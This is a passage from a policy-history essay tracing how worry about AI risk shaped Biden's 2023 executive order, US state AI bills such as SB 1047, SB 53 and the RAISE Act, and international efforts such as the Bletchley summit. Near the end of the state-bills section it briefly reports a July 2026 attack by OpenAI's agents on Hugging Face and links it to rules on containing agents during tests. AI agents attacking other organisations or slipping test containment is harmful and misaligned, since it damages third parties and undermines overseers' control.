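On 19 April he told another Senate panel, in testimony titled *Artificial Intelligence*, that the government should use the Defense Production Act to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and models. His example of a large training run was 10<sup>27</sup> "bit operations". The chip rules multiply the number of operations by the number of bits. If he was counting the same way, his example equals about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations at 16 bits, which is not far below the limit in the order.

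GPT-4 and the pause letter came out between the two hearings, and either could have made Matheny more ambitious. But the April hearing was before a subcommittee of the Armed Services Committee, where a witness would naturally bring up a defence law.

On 19 September, six weeks before Biden signed the order, Jeff Alstott gave the figure of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott 2023). Alstott was a senior scientist at RAND who had worked at the White House.

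#### Did the order adopt RAND's proposals?

In December 2023 Politico reported that Alstott and others at RAND had helped to draft the order. Senator Ted Cruz (2024), the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote in a letter demanding documents from Matheny that Politico had found RAND gave the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for section 4, on safety and security. A RAND spokesperson described its contribution more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions. Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help a few days before Biden signed the order.

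Cruz went further and claimed that the order "captures all six" of Alstott's recommendations. We can check that by comparing the two texts.

| Alstott's recommendation | Section 4 of the order |
|---|---|
| Clusters of more than 10,000 advanced chips: report them, secure them, and identify customers who run very large computations | Owners report large clusters and their location; cloud companies identify only foreign customers |
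| Developers must secure models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Same threshold, but developers only report what security they have |
| Independent assessment of these models, with unsafe ones held back | Developers report their own test results; no power to hold a model back |
| A safe harbour for sharing safety problems | None |
| Suppliers of DNA and DNA-making machines must know their customers | Suppliers encouraged to screen customers; federally funded researchers must use suppliers that follow the framework |
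| Suppliers must screen DNA above a set length, such as 50 base pairs | Same framework, with no length given |

The order covers five of Alstott's six subjects but weakens his recommendations on nearly all of them. The largest difference is over independent assessment, which would have let the government stop a company from releasing a model. The White House may have agreed with Alstott but doubted that a president could do this without Congress, so the omission doesn't prove that his advice was unwelcome.

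The shared threshold is good evidence that the same people worked on both texts. It can't show who thought of the number, because a think tank exchanging drafts with officials can also learn from those officials. The lower limit for biological models does not appear in any of the three testimonies.

Comparing texts in this way can also give credit to groups that had none of RAND's access. In April 2023, the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, published *The Needed Executive Actions to Address the Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (Conner, 2023). The report called for an executive order that would put the Blueprint into practice. It recommended a White House council on AI, a plan for job losses, and a review of extreme threats, including "runaway" general AI. Biden's order set up such a council and covers much of the same ground, so a senator could have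 written a letter much like Cruz's about the think tank's influence.

Politico's reporting on the drafts is therefore better evidence of RAND's influence than the resemblance between the texts. But several later accounts, including Cruz's letter and Politico's own *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, repeat that reporting without adding to it. Publishing the drafts with their dates would settle most of the argument.

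RAND may have written much of the clause, but Ben Buchanan, a White House adviser, could probably have written a similar one without its help. He understood computing power as well as anyone at RAND did. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Matheny had brought him from CSET into the White House in 2021, and that he was the special adviser on AI by the time of the order. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed all ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff.

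In either case, the clause came from people who had worried about powerful AI before ChatGPT. The difference from 2022 was that the president now wanted an order.

### The money and the fellows

Open Philanthropy, which had funded CSET, gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 to study risks from advanced AI and another $10 million in May for biosecurity. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation* (2023) records a further $10.5 million in October for Matheny to spend as he chose, including on a training programme and a centre for research on China. RAND denies that any funder influences its conclusions.

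The October gift came too late to have much effect on the order. The earlier grants could have paid for staff time, but they probably didn't change Matheny's mind, since he had studied existential risk at Oxford years before and had already asked for hardware tracking in March. In *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (Schreckinger, 2023), Politico reporter Brendan Bordelon said that even critics thought most of these people sincerely believed in the danger, but he worried that so much money from one source made it hard for experts in Washington to disagree in public.

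Bordelon also wrote that some RAND employees were concerned that the think tank had become a vehicle for effective altruism, a movement that gives great weight to existential risks.

A second Politico investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), found that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. It paid them through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places people with technical knowledge in government. All three of Chuck Schumer's main allies on AI legislation had a Horizon fellow in their office.

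Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme did not pursue particular policies or screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk. An Open Philanthropy spokesperson said the foundation had played no active role in choosing or placing fellows. In an August 2022 document that Politico found, Open Philanthropy welcomed candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophes, but also said the programme valued ideological diversity.

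The fellows in Congress can't account for the order, because Congress didn't write it. Other fellows worked in the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. The order gave Homeland Security several tasks related to catastrophic risks, such as assessing whether AI could help people make biological weapons, but Politico doesn't report that any fellow worked on them.

Licensing is a better test of the network's power. In April 2023 Alstott sent a licensing proposal for advanced AI to an outside group and wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff. Matheny also recommended licensing, but neither Congress nor Biden introduced it.

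Critics such as Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had co-written the Blueprint, feared that talk of catastrophe would draw attention away from problems that AI was already causing. The order doesn't seem to have neglected those problems. Labour and civil rights groups had also lobbied the White House, and Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who had spent the summer pressing it not to forget algorithmic bias, said she was "thrilled" with the result. Political Wire's *The Politics of Biden's New AI Order* (2023) quotes Politico's suggestion that the White House made the order so large to hide the tension between these factions. If so, the competition between them helped both get what they wanted, at least in the text of the order.

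Without the surge, Biden would probably still have issued guidance on agencies' use of AI and some instructions on civil rights before leaving office. It seems much less likely that his senior advisers would have met three times a week about AI, as Reed had them do in 2023, or that the president would have used a defence law to require OpenAI to answer questions about its next model. Biden very probably would not have issued an order with that requirement by the end of 2023 without the surge.

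### What outlasted the revocation

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. This ended the duty to report powerful models, because the Commerce Department had proposed a permanent rule in September 2024 but never finalized it. The order's instructions on civil rights lapsed too.

Provisions with an older basis survived better. NIST's framework stayed in use, as did the companion guide on generative AI that the order had requested. The research resource continued as a pilot. In April 2025 Trump's budget office replaced Biden's guidance on agencies' use of AI but kept chief AI officers and special safeguards for high-impact uses. In May Trump ordered his staff to revise the DNA screening framework instead of abandoning it. Executive Order 13984 remained in force, although the Commerce Department had still not finished the rules for cloud companies.

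The 10<sup>26</sup> threshold survived as well, since state legislators had already borrowed it for their own bills.

In May 2026 Trump's advisers came close to reviving part of the order he had revoked. Fortune's *Trump's AI policy team is on the cusp of implementing many Biden-era* (2026) called the change a "head-spinning policy pirouette". Encode, an AI advocacy group, described reports that the White House was considering an order under which the government would test and approve models before release. Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, compared the process to approving a drug. The administration was also meeting technology companies about Mythos, an Anthropic model that raised serious fears about cybersecurity.

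These officials had attacked Biden's order as too burdensome, so loyalty to it can't explain their interest in testing. An alarming enough model seems able to put testing on the agenda of even a hostile government, but opponents can still block it. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that David Sacks and Mark Zuckerberg helped persuade Trump not to sign later that month.

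## US state AI bills

State legislators introduced 634 AI bills in 2024 and 1,208 in 2025, according to *2025 State of State AI Policy*, a review by the legislation-tracking firm MultiState. Tracing the history of every bill is impractical, but a researcher can sort them by lineage, trace an example from each group back to its earliest drafts, and estimate the size of each group. Random examples would be ideal, but the ones below are well known, so they are better evidence of where a group's ideas came from than of what its typical bill was like.

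Most of the bills continue work that legislators had begun before ChatGPT, on subjects such as discrimination, fake images and government computing. The surge probably led legislators to introduce many of these bills sooner. Only one or two percent of the bills are about catastrophe, and the surge did much more to cause those.

### What the trackers count

Many researchers start from the annual lists of AI bills published by the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL). VCU RISE, a research institute at Virginia Commonwealth University, combined these lists and found 888 bills from 2019 to 2024. CAID, a data centre at the University of Denver, instead searches bills for about 128 word patterns. The figures below from CAID's *Tracking AI Policy in the U.S. States* cover only bills whose main subject is AI. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) counts only bills that could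 affect how private companies develop or use AI.

Others count only enacted laws. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026) counts a law if its final text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence". *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) gives the count made by a technology policy centre at New York University.

| Count | Up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
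|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills on NCSL's lists | 286 in 2019–2022 | 132 | 470 | 1,033 | – |
| Bills, CAID | 64 in 2022 | 328 | – | 657 | – |
| Bills, BSA | about 35 in 2022 | 191 | almost 700 | – | – |
| Bills, MultiState | – | under 200 | 634 | 1,208 | 1,561 by March |
| Bills, Gluck and colleagues | – | – | – | 210 | – |
| Laws, Stanford HAI | fewer than 10 in 2020 | 49 | 131 | 150 | – |
| Laws, MultiState | – | – | 99 | 144 | – |
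| Laws, Brennen | – | – | – | 159 | 109 by 1 July |

NCSL's figure for 2025 comes from the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025 Supplemental* (2025), and Stanford's figures for 2023 and 2024 come from an earlier edition of Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance*. The figure of 286 is VCU RISE's total minus the figures for 2023 and 2024. The figure of 35 follows from the 440 percent rise that BSA, the software trade group, reported in *State and Local Legislatures Escalate Focus on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023).

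We can't compare figures from different rows. Comparing BSA's count for 2022 with CAID's for 2023 would suggest a ninefold rise in the number of bills, but each tracker's own figures show roughly a fivefold rise. Even a single tracker's figures can be hard to compare. Bloomberg Law's *AI Measures Expected at Forefront for State Legislatures in 2025* (2024) gave BSA's count for 2024 as at least 407, and a week later BSA (2024) put it at almost 700. The lower figure was probably months old.

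CAID says that ChatGPT "likely" catalysed the rise in 2023, but part of that rise may come from CAID's sorting of bills by legislative session. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* notes that most states run two-year sessions that begin in odd-numbered years. If CAID dates a whole session to its first year, some of its 328 bills for 2023 are from 2024.

The largest jump in AI bills on NCSL's lists came in 2024. The delay doesn't rule out an effect of ChatGPT, because OpenAI released it only about five weeks before most legislatures began their 2023 sessions, which left little time to draft bills for that year.

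In *Patchwork or Consensus?*, Hayden (2026) counts 276 state AI laws since 2023. The count starts that year because Hayden assumes that ChatGPT shaped the later legislative sessions. To test that assumption, we need to know what legislators were doing about AI before 2023.

### Legislators before ChatGPT

State legislatures considered more than 150 bills on AI and algorithms between 2019 and 2022, according to *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff. They surveyed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, and 129 offices in 44 states responded. They also studied the debates over four laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois, and found that both parties broadly supported action on AI, including some regulation. Only about 2 percent of those surveyed responded, and they may have been the offices already interested in AI, but the four laws did pass.

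Jacobson and colleagues found that the bills' supporters often avoided a partisan fight by attaching AI to a field where the parties were less divided. The researchers call this "subsystem shopping". This approach left rules on algorithms scattered through fields such as insurance and hiring, where later legislators could extend them.

*Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) found that states made less AI policy when unemployment or inflation was rising, and that Democrats and liberals were more likely to vote for AI bills that protected consumers. It is less clear whether states under full Democratic control adopted more AI policy. Parinandi said on the Niskanen Center's podcast *Making AI policy* (2025) that they did, but Jacobson and colleagues read the same study as finding that party control did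 not explain adoption.

If the finding about inflation still held in 2023, states would have passed more AI laws that year even without ChatGPT, because US inflation fell from about 9 percent in June 2022 to 3 percent a year later. But the data cover only 2018 to 2022, and in 2020 the pandemic both raised unemployment and cut many legislative sessions short. The pattern may therefore reflect the pandemic more than anything specific to AI.

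Parinandi's data also showed no sign that states were copying one another's AI laws by 2022. He used NCSL's database too, but found 181 bills, while VCU RISE's totals imply 286.

### How to trace a bill

When Colorado's SB 205 was introduced in April 2024, it would have required developers of general-purpose AI models to have a copyright policy and to summarise their training content in detail. The European Parliament had approved the same two duties a month earlier as part of the AI Act, and Colorado's drafters very probably took them from there. Colorado's legislators removed both before they passed the bill. This effect of the surge, which reached Colorado through the AI Act, therefore appears only in earlier versions of the bill, which state legislatures publish.

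Sponsors' records show what they worked on before a bill. Axios' *States are introducing 50 AI-related bills per week* (2024) reported that some of the most prominent AI bill authors had previously worked on state privacy laws. In most states, a bill's sponsor is the legislator who introduces it. In California, sponsors also include outside groups that propose and campaign for a bill, and the legislature's published analyses name these groups.

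Some organisations write model bills for legislators to adapt, so the same wording can appear in a dozen states without their legislators having coordinated. The Cato Institute's *States remain AI regulatory leader* mentions a model AI bill from the conservative group ALEC. It also mentions a working group that NCSL formed to coordinate the states' approaches.

Researchers can also look for wording that bills in different states share. *The State of State AI Laws 2023*, by the privacy advocacy group EPIC (2023), found that several 2023 privacy bills contained AI provisions mirroring those in other states' privacy laws. Software can compare thousands of bills this way, and the ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group, recommends that legislatures publish bills in a standard format to make this easier. The ACLU used topic modelling, which groups texts by the words that tend to occur together. This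 method can sort bills by theme but can't show who copied whom.

A bill's stated purpose is less useful. The Future of Privacy Forum (2024) quotes SB 1047, California's bill on catastrophic risk, as aiming for AI that is "safe, equitable, and sustainable", a description that could place the bill in almost any group.

### Where the 2024 bills came from

#### Discrimination by algorithms

Colorado's SB 205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, required developers and users of AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions about jobs, housing, loans and similar matters. Its sponsor in the state senate, Robert Rodriguez, had worked with James Maroney, a Connecticut senator whose SB 2 was very similar. Connecticut's senate passed SB 2 in April 2024, but the governor threatened to veto it and the house never voted on it.

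Both bills extended older rules. In 2019, Illinois passed a law on using AI to assess job applicants' video interviews, and in 2021, New York City required bias audits of hiring software. That year Colorado restricted insurers' use of discriminatory algorithms and adopted a privacy law that Rodriguez co-sponsored. The privacy law let people opt out of profiling for decisions with "legal or similarly significant effects" on them, and SB 205 defined the decisions it covered in nearly the same words. The phrase goes back to the EU's data protection law of 2016. A group of state legislators wrote in IAPP's *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation* (2024) that they had been working together since 2022, so they may have started before or after ChatGPT's release that November.

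This line of bills would therefore have existed without the surge, though a broad law might not have passed by 2024. Consumer Reports' *State AI Legislation Tracker* (2024) counted 20 bills on automated decisions that year. Two became law, Colorado's and an Illinois bill on employment.

In August 2024 a reporter quoted in LexisNexis' *AI at NCSL Summit, AI Enactments in IL & More* (2024) expected versions of Colorado's law in a dozen more states the following year. Instead, Virginia's governor vetoed one, and Texas removed most of the duties on private companies from its own bill before passing it. Colorado postponed its 2024 law from February to mid-2026. Its legislators revised it that year and, as Brennen reports, significantly reduced its scope.

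#### Deepfakes

In 2019, Texas and California passed laws against deepfakes (realistic fake recordings) of election candidates, and Virginia added fake images to its law against sharing sexual images without consent. Marc Berman, who wrote California's election law, got it extended in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release. In 2024 he wrote a broader law requiring large online platforms to block or label such material, which a federal judge struck down in 2025.

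The number of states with laws on election deepfakes rose from five at the end of 2023 to 19 by September 2024. A presidential election was approaching, and in January 2024 voters in New Hampshire received calls with a fake recording of President Biden's voice. The election and the calls explain these laws much better than ChatGPT does, since it produced only text when it came out. ChatGPT may still have helped by making AI a popular subject for bills.

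#### Voice and likeness

Of the state AI bills, Tennessee's ELVIS Act of March 2024 has the clearest origins. It amended a 1984 law that gave people rights over the commercial use of their name and likeness, adding protection for their voice. Axios attributes Tennessee's burst of AI bills to the local music industry, though it misdates the act to January, when the governor announced the proposal. In April 2023, an anonymous producer had alarmed record companies by releasing a song that imitated the voices of Drake and The Weeknd. The act came from events like this and from an industry that knew how to lobby for its property rights.

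#### Government use and study commissions

Vermont set up an AI task force in 2018. It recommended a permanent body, and a May 2022 law created one and required an inventory of the state's AI systems. Connecticut required an inventory in 2023, and Maryland did so in 2024. An inventory is an obvious first step for any government that doesn't know what software it uses, so Maryland could have required one without copying the others.

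Bills on government use of AI or on studies of it are the largest group among those that passed. VCU RISE found that of the 142 measures legislatures approved from 2019 to 2024, 52 dealt with government use and 36 with studies, though some did both. *Regulating AI* (2026) counts 31 states that have set up AI committees, 18 of which have published reports.

The surge probably affected study commissions more than most bills, since a legislature can create a commission quickly when a subject becomes prominent and nobody has agreed on rules. But the practice predates the surge. *Assessing the State of AI Policy* (2024) records that Alabama created a council on AI by law in 2021.

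#### Catastrophic risk

California state senator Scott Wiener published an outline of an AI safety bill in September 2023 and introduced it as SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in Biden's executive order, at a cost of more than $100 million. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage in certain kinds of disaster.

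The bill's three outside sponsors were Economic Security California Action, Encode (then a youth group), and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement. This sponsorship is much stronger evidence of the campaigners' influence than a resemblance between texts, because sponsors openly help prepare a bill.

No state law before ChatGPT did anything similar. Wiener might have taken up the subject eventually, but without the surge there would very probably have been no such bill by February 2024. Any bill would also have lacked the threshold taken from the order, because the order would not have existed.

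### What share was about catastrophe

Gluck and colleagues classified by subject 210 bills from 2025 that would affect private companies. Roughly six (2.9 percent) dealt with foundation models or the most powerful models, and roughly eleven (5.4 percent) dealt with "AI safety". If no bill is in both categories, the two categories make up about 8 percent of the 210 bills and about 1.7 percent of NCSL's 1,033. The first category alone makes up about 0.6 percent of NCSL's bills. The share concerned with catastrophic risk is probably nearer 0.6 percent than 1.7 percent, because a bill can be about safety without being about catastrophe.

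No comparable breakdown exists for 2024. Besides SB 1047, at least one other bill was aimed at the models themselves. Louisiana considered a bill that would have required developers to register foundation models with the state, according to *Navigating the United States Legislative Landscape on Voice Privacy* (2024), though registration may have nothing to do with catastrophic risk. Even ten bills on catastrophic risk would be only 1.6 percent of the 634 bills MultiState counted that year.

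A similar share of enacted laws, two of the 144 that MultiState counted for 2025, were mainly about catastrophic risk (California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act). The Institute for Family Studies (2026) found that only 26 of the 136 laws in an earlier version of MultiState's count directly regulated AI companies.

Warnings about catastrophe produced at most a small share of the state AI laws, though they may have produced the ones that apply to the most powerful models.

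### After the veto of SB 1047

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used for anything risky. On the same day he announced that experts would advise the state on rules for AI. Early in 2025 Wiener introduced SB 53, which kept two of the less controversial parts of SB 1047, protection for whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. The experts recommended more transparency in their final report on 17 June 2025, and in July Wiener added duties to the bill that followed the report's recommendations. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025.

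SB 53 grew out of SB 1047. Both bills had the same author, and SB 53 drew on a report that the governor commissioned when he vetoed the earlier bill. In March 2025, New York Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the RAISE Act, which also drew on SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. The maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million.

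| Provision | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
| Written safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes, from 2026 | No | No |

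*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes both state laws as centred on transparency. They mostly require a company to say how it manages catastrophic risks and then to do what it said. Neither law includes the strictest parts of SB 1047.

Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, argued after the veto that safety groups had asked for too much while the policy window was open. He thought they had united their opponents and had not obviously made a serious safety law by 2028 more likely. He was too pessimistic about the near future, since two states passed laws within thirteen months, but he was right about the opposition. In 2025, technology investors and executives put more than $100 million into a political group, Leading the Future, which chose Bores as its first target.

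Events after 2024 also helped the two laws pass. Trump revoked Biden's order, which left no federal duty to report on powerful models and gave states a reason to act. In July 2025, the US Senate rejected a ban on state AI laws. Models had also improved a great deal. These events can explain why the bills passed in 2025, but they explain much less of the text, because legislators had already debated most of it in 2024.

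#### The 2026 sessions

Later events explain far more of what states did in 2026. The most active subject was companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner. Brennen reports that legislators introduced more than 100 bills on them and enacted 14. Most of the new laws built on ones that California and New York had passed in 2025. By then, parents had sued chatbot companies over the suicides of their teenage children. These products depend on the technology behind ChatGPT, but the laws respond to those deaths rather than to anything campaigners said in 2023.

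Laws on the most powerful models spread more slowly. Connecticut adopted only whistleblower protections. Illinois's legislature passed SB 315, which follows the California and New York laws and adds a yearly outside audit. The audit idea may come from SB 1047, which had contained one, but it was also circulating widely by then. An Ohio bill of December 2025 would license independent organisations to assess AI, and a draft federal bill of June 2026 proposed something similar, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). Comparing the successive drafts of SB 315 with these texts would help show which of them Illinois legislators used.

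The best-known AI incident of 2026, an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, happened too late to have prompted the Illinois bill. The attack took place between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), and Brennen had already reported the bill's passage on 6 July. The attack could have affected what governors and legislators did afterwards. Brennen listed California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states still considering significant bills on chatbots or the most powerful models. If legislators amended those bills after July to add rules on containing AI agents during tests, the attack would be a more likely source of those rules than any draft from 2023 or 2024.

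## International AI initiatives

Governments were making international agreements about AI years before ChatGPT's release. In May 2019 the OECD's members, most of them rich democracies, adopted a set of AI principles. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) summarises these as calling for AI that is inclusive, human-centred, fair, transparent, safe and accountable. A month later the G20, which includes China, endorsed similar principles. The 2023 surge of concern may still have started some initiatives, hurried others or changed their subject.

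In the table, the first mandate is the earliest public decision or proposal by someone with the power to start the work.

| Initiative | First mandate | Launch or signature | Change of subject during 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI principles | 2018 (expert group) | May 2019 | None in the principles; the OECD began reporting on generative AI and revised its definition of AI |
| Global Partnership on AI | December 2018 (Canada and France) | June 2020 | Added work on generative AI |
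| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | November 2019 | November 2021 | None in the text; UNESCO issued guidance on generative AI in education |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | September 2019 | September 2024 | Small changes to the draft |
| UN advisory body on AI | June 2020 (Secretary-General's roadmap) | October 2023 | It had no members before 2023 |
| Summit on military AI, The Hague | 2022 (Dutch government) | February 2023 | None |
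| G7 Hiroshima process | Spring 2023 | May 2023; code of conduct October 2023 | From generative AI in general towards the most advanced systems |
| Bletchley Park summit | June 2023 | November 2023 | Narrowed to "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable models |

Five of these eight initiatives were launched or signed after ChatGPT's release, but work on only two of them, the Hiroshima process and the Bletchley summit, began after it. Judging by launch date would therefore greatly overstate the surge's effect.

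The military summit took place only eleven weeks after ChatGPT's release, and the Dutch government had been planning it since the previous year. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed its call for responsible military use of AI. According to Ritchie and colleagues, Bletchley was the first time all the leading AI nations had signed a joint commitment on global AI risk. The subject was new, but the United States and China had endorsed the same documents on AI at least twice before Bletchley.

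The surge seems to have affected when the UN's AI advisory body was formed, rather than whether it was. António Guterres proposed the body in 2020, and it still had no members three years later. The surge is an obvious explanation for why he finally appointed them, but he also had a deadline that predated ChatGPT. In September 2022, the UN General Assembly scheduled a "Summit of the Future" for September 2024, and TIME reported that the body's second report was due by the end of August 2024. Guterres would therefore have had to appoint members at about this time even without the surge.

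The surge had more influence on the Hiroshima process, although the G7 already existed and Japan was due to host it in 2023 anyway. In May the G7 leaders asked for talks on subjects such as copyright and disinformation. According to Verdict's timeline, they called for policies to protect human rights, privacy and personal data. By October they had the code of conduct whose list of catastrophic dangers the AI Act's drafters copied. Parts of that list, including a phrase about "the effects of system interaction and tool use", match the voluntary commitments that the White House had obtained from AI companies in July. So the G7 very probably took some of its concern about catastrophe from the US government between May and October.

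### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, separate from the EU. In September 2019 its ministers set up a committee to examine whether a treaty on AI was feasible. The committee published a study in December 2020 and a treaty outline a year later. Negotiations began in April 2022, and the ministers wanted a text by November 2023.

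When OpenAI released ChatGPT, the treaty already had a negotiating committee and a deadline less than a year away. The negotiators missed that deadline, finishing in March 2024, and the treaty opened for signature in September 2024. The surge evidently didn't make the treaty arrive ahead of schedule. It could have caused some of the delay by making governments care more about the result. But international negotiations often overrun, and these included a dispute about how far to bind private companies, which would have been difficult in any year.

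The surge had little effect on the text either. A draft dated 6 January 2023, five weeks after ChatGPT's release, already had much of the structure of the final treaty. It covered human rights, democracy and the rule of law, set out general principles such as equality and transparency, and provided for risk assessments and remedies when AI harms people.

Two features of the final version may reflect the capability shock. It uses the OECD's definition of AI as revised in November 2023, which added "content" to the things an AI system can produce. It also calls for countries' transparency rules to cover the identification of AI-generated content. The revised definition is weak evidence, because the European Commission had already included "content" in its own definition of AI in 2021.

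The treaty also requires countries to consider whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban. The committee had already raised both in its outline of December 2021, before the pause letter. The outline was concerned with uses of AI that violate human rights, while the pause letter was about training more powerful models. The treaty has no special rules for the most powerful models and doesn't mention extinction or loss of control. Its negotiators had a 2019 mandate on a different subject, and there is no sign that catastrophic-risk advocacy changed what they wrote.

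### The British turn

British policy changed much faster. In a white paper (a formal statement of policy) published on 29 March 2023, Rishi Sunak's government wrote that specific rules for foundation models would be "premature". Existing regulators would deal with the uses of AI, and nobody would regulate the technology itself. The white paper mentioned existential risk only in passing, as an example of a high-impact, low-probability danger. Ten weeks later, Sunak announced an international summit on the most serious risks of AI.

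The white paper appeared a week after the pause letter, too soon for officials to have rewritten it in response. It is therefore a good record of the government's thinking four months after the release of ChatGPT and only two weeks after that of GPT-4, before most of the best-known warnings. ChatGPT had led ministers to discuss foundation models, but not to regulate them.

Concern about severe AI risks existed in Britain before 2023. In a 2019 speech to the UN, Boris Johnson, then prime minister, wondered whether AI would bring helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators sent back from the future". Ritchie and colleagues note that the government's 2021 AI strategy ended with a section proposing future work on catastrophic dangers. In 2018 a House of Lords committee had proposed a global summit in London by the end of 2019, though on the ethical use of AI. No government took up the idea for five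 years, so something else probably revived it.

#### Hogarth's essay

In April 2023 the technology investor Ian Hogarth published an essay in the *Financial Times* warning about a race to build "God-like AI". Hogarth, who had also signed the pause letter, wrote that people were "not powerless to slow down this race". In June Sunak put him in charge of the government's new AI taskforce.

Sunak is unlikely to have appointed Hogarth if he disliked the essay, so the appointment is much better evidence of the essay's influence than a mention in a speech would be. But Sunak may have chosen Hogarth because he already shared Hogarth's views. Hogarth had also co-written a yearly survey of AI since 2018 and invested in several AI companies, including Anthropic, so he could have been a candidate without the essay.

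#### Who thought of the summit?

On 24 May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. The UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), a joint statement with the companies, lists "existential threats" among the risks they discussed. It is dated six days before the extinction statement, so Sunak was already willing to use such language in public. It also defends the white paper and doesn't mention a summit.

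Later accounts disagree about how the summit came up. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), Sunak invited the executives to a summit that Britain was already planning to host. Ritchie and colleagues write that the executives argued Britain could lead one. Both may be right if the executives were encouraging a plan that officials already had.

Two people with knowledge of the meeting told TIME that Sunak asked the executives why they had signed what was evidently the extinction statement, which the Center for AI Safety had not yet published. The executives could have already signed it and Sunak could have heard about it, but TIME published its account more than a year and a half after the meeting, and its informants may have merged two conversations. If so, they could also be wrong about when the planning began.

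If Britain was already planning the summit on 24 May, the extinction statement can't have been the source of the idea. The statement might still have influenced the decision to go ahead or the way Sunak presented the summit. The UK government's 7 June announcement, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, cites the warning experts had issued "last week". It gives no venue and no date more precise than "this autumn", which fits a hurried decision, though governments often announce summits before settling the details.

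The announcement is good evidence that officials found the extinction statement useful, but weak evidence that the summit depended on it. It also mentions the G7 leaders, who had discussed AI in Hiroshima in May. An internal paper from early or mid-May proposing a summit would largely settle whether the plan came before the statement. Without one, it seems more likely than not that Sunak would have held an AI summit even if the Center for AI Safety had not published the statement, since he was already discussing existential threats and looking for an international role.

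#### Motives at home

Sunak had several reasons unrelated to AI risk for wanting a summit. Growth was weak, and he hoped technology would improve it. The June announcement boasted that AI contributed £3.7 billion to the British economy, that OpenAI and Anthropic had opened London offices, and that leaving the EU let Britain act "more quickly and agilely". Outside the EU, Britain also needed a new way to influence international rules. *AI Safety Summit* (O'Sullivan, 2023), published by the think tank Chatham House, argued that Britain should use the summit to take on a problem-solving role in governing AI.

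Sunak could also win personal credit from the summit. He was well behind in the polls, and commentators suspected that he wanted a legacy. *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, from the Institute for Government, judged that he would be happy with the relatively optimistic story the event gave him.

These motives help explain why Britain hosted the summit, but not why its policy changed between March and June. Brexit, slow growth and bad polls were already concerns in March, when the government presented Britain as a lightly regulated place to build AI. Something must have made leadership on safety look like a better way to pursue the same aims. Hogarth's essay, Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, the G7 meeting and the extinction statement all came between the March white paper and the June announcement, while ChatGPT gained users and people became familiar with GPT-4.

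#### Shaping the agenda

Outside experts and organisations had a clearer effect on what the summit covered than on whether it happened. In July two think tanks concerned with extreme risks, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Centre for the Governance of AI, had a joint paper on regulating frontier models, which the former presented to Sunak's advisers. In September the government said the summit would focus on frontier AI. The announcement of 7 June had already mentioned "frontier systems", so the think tanks didn't introduce the term, but they may have helped make frontier AI the summit's whole subject. Ritchie and colleagues work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, so they aren't entirely outside observers of this history.

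Haydn Belfield of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk said in 2023 that such groups had petitioned the government for years. He wasn't sure they had got any better at it, but he thought the world had got worse. Lobbyists sometimes play down their influence, but his remark implies that events made ministers more willing to listen.

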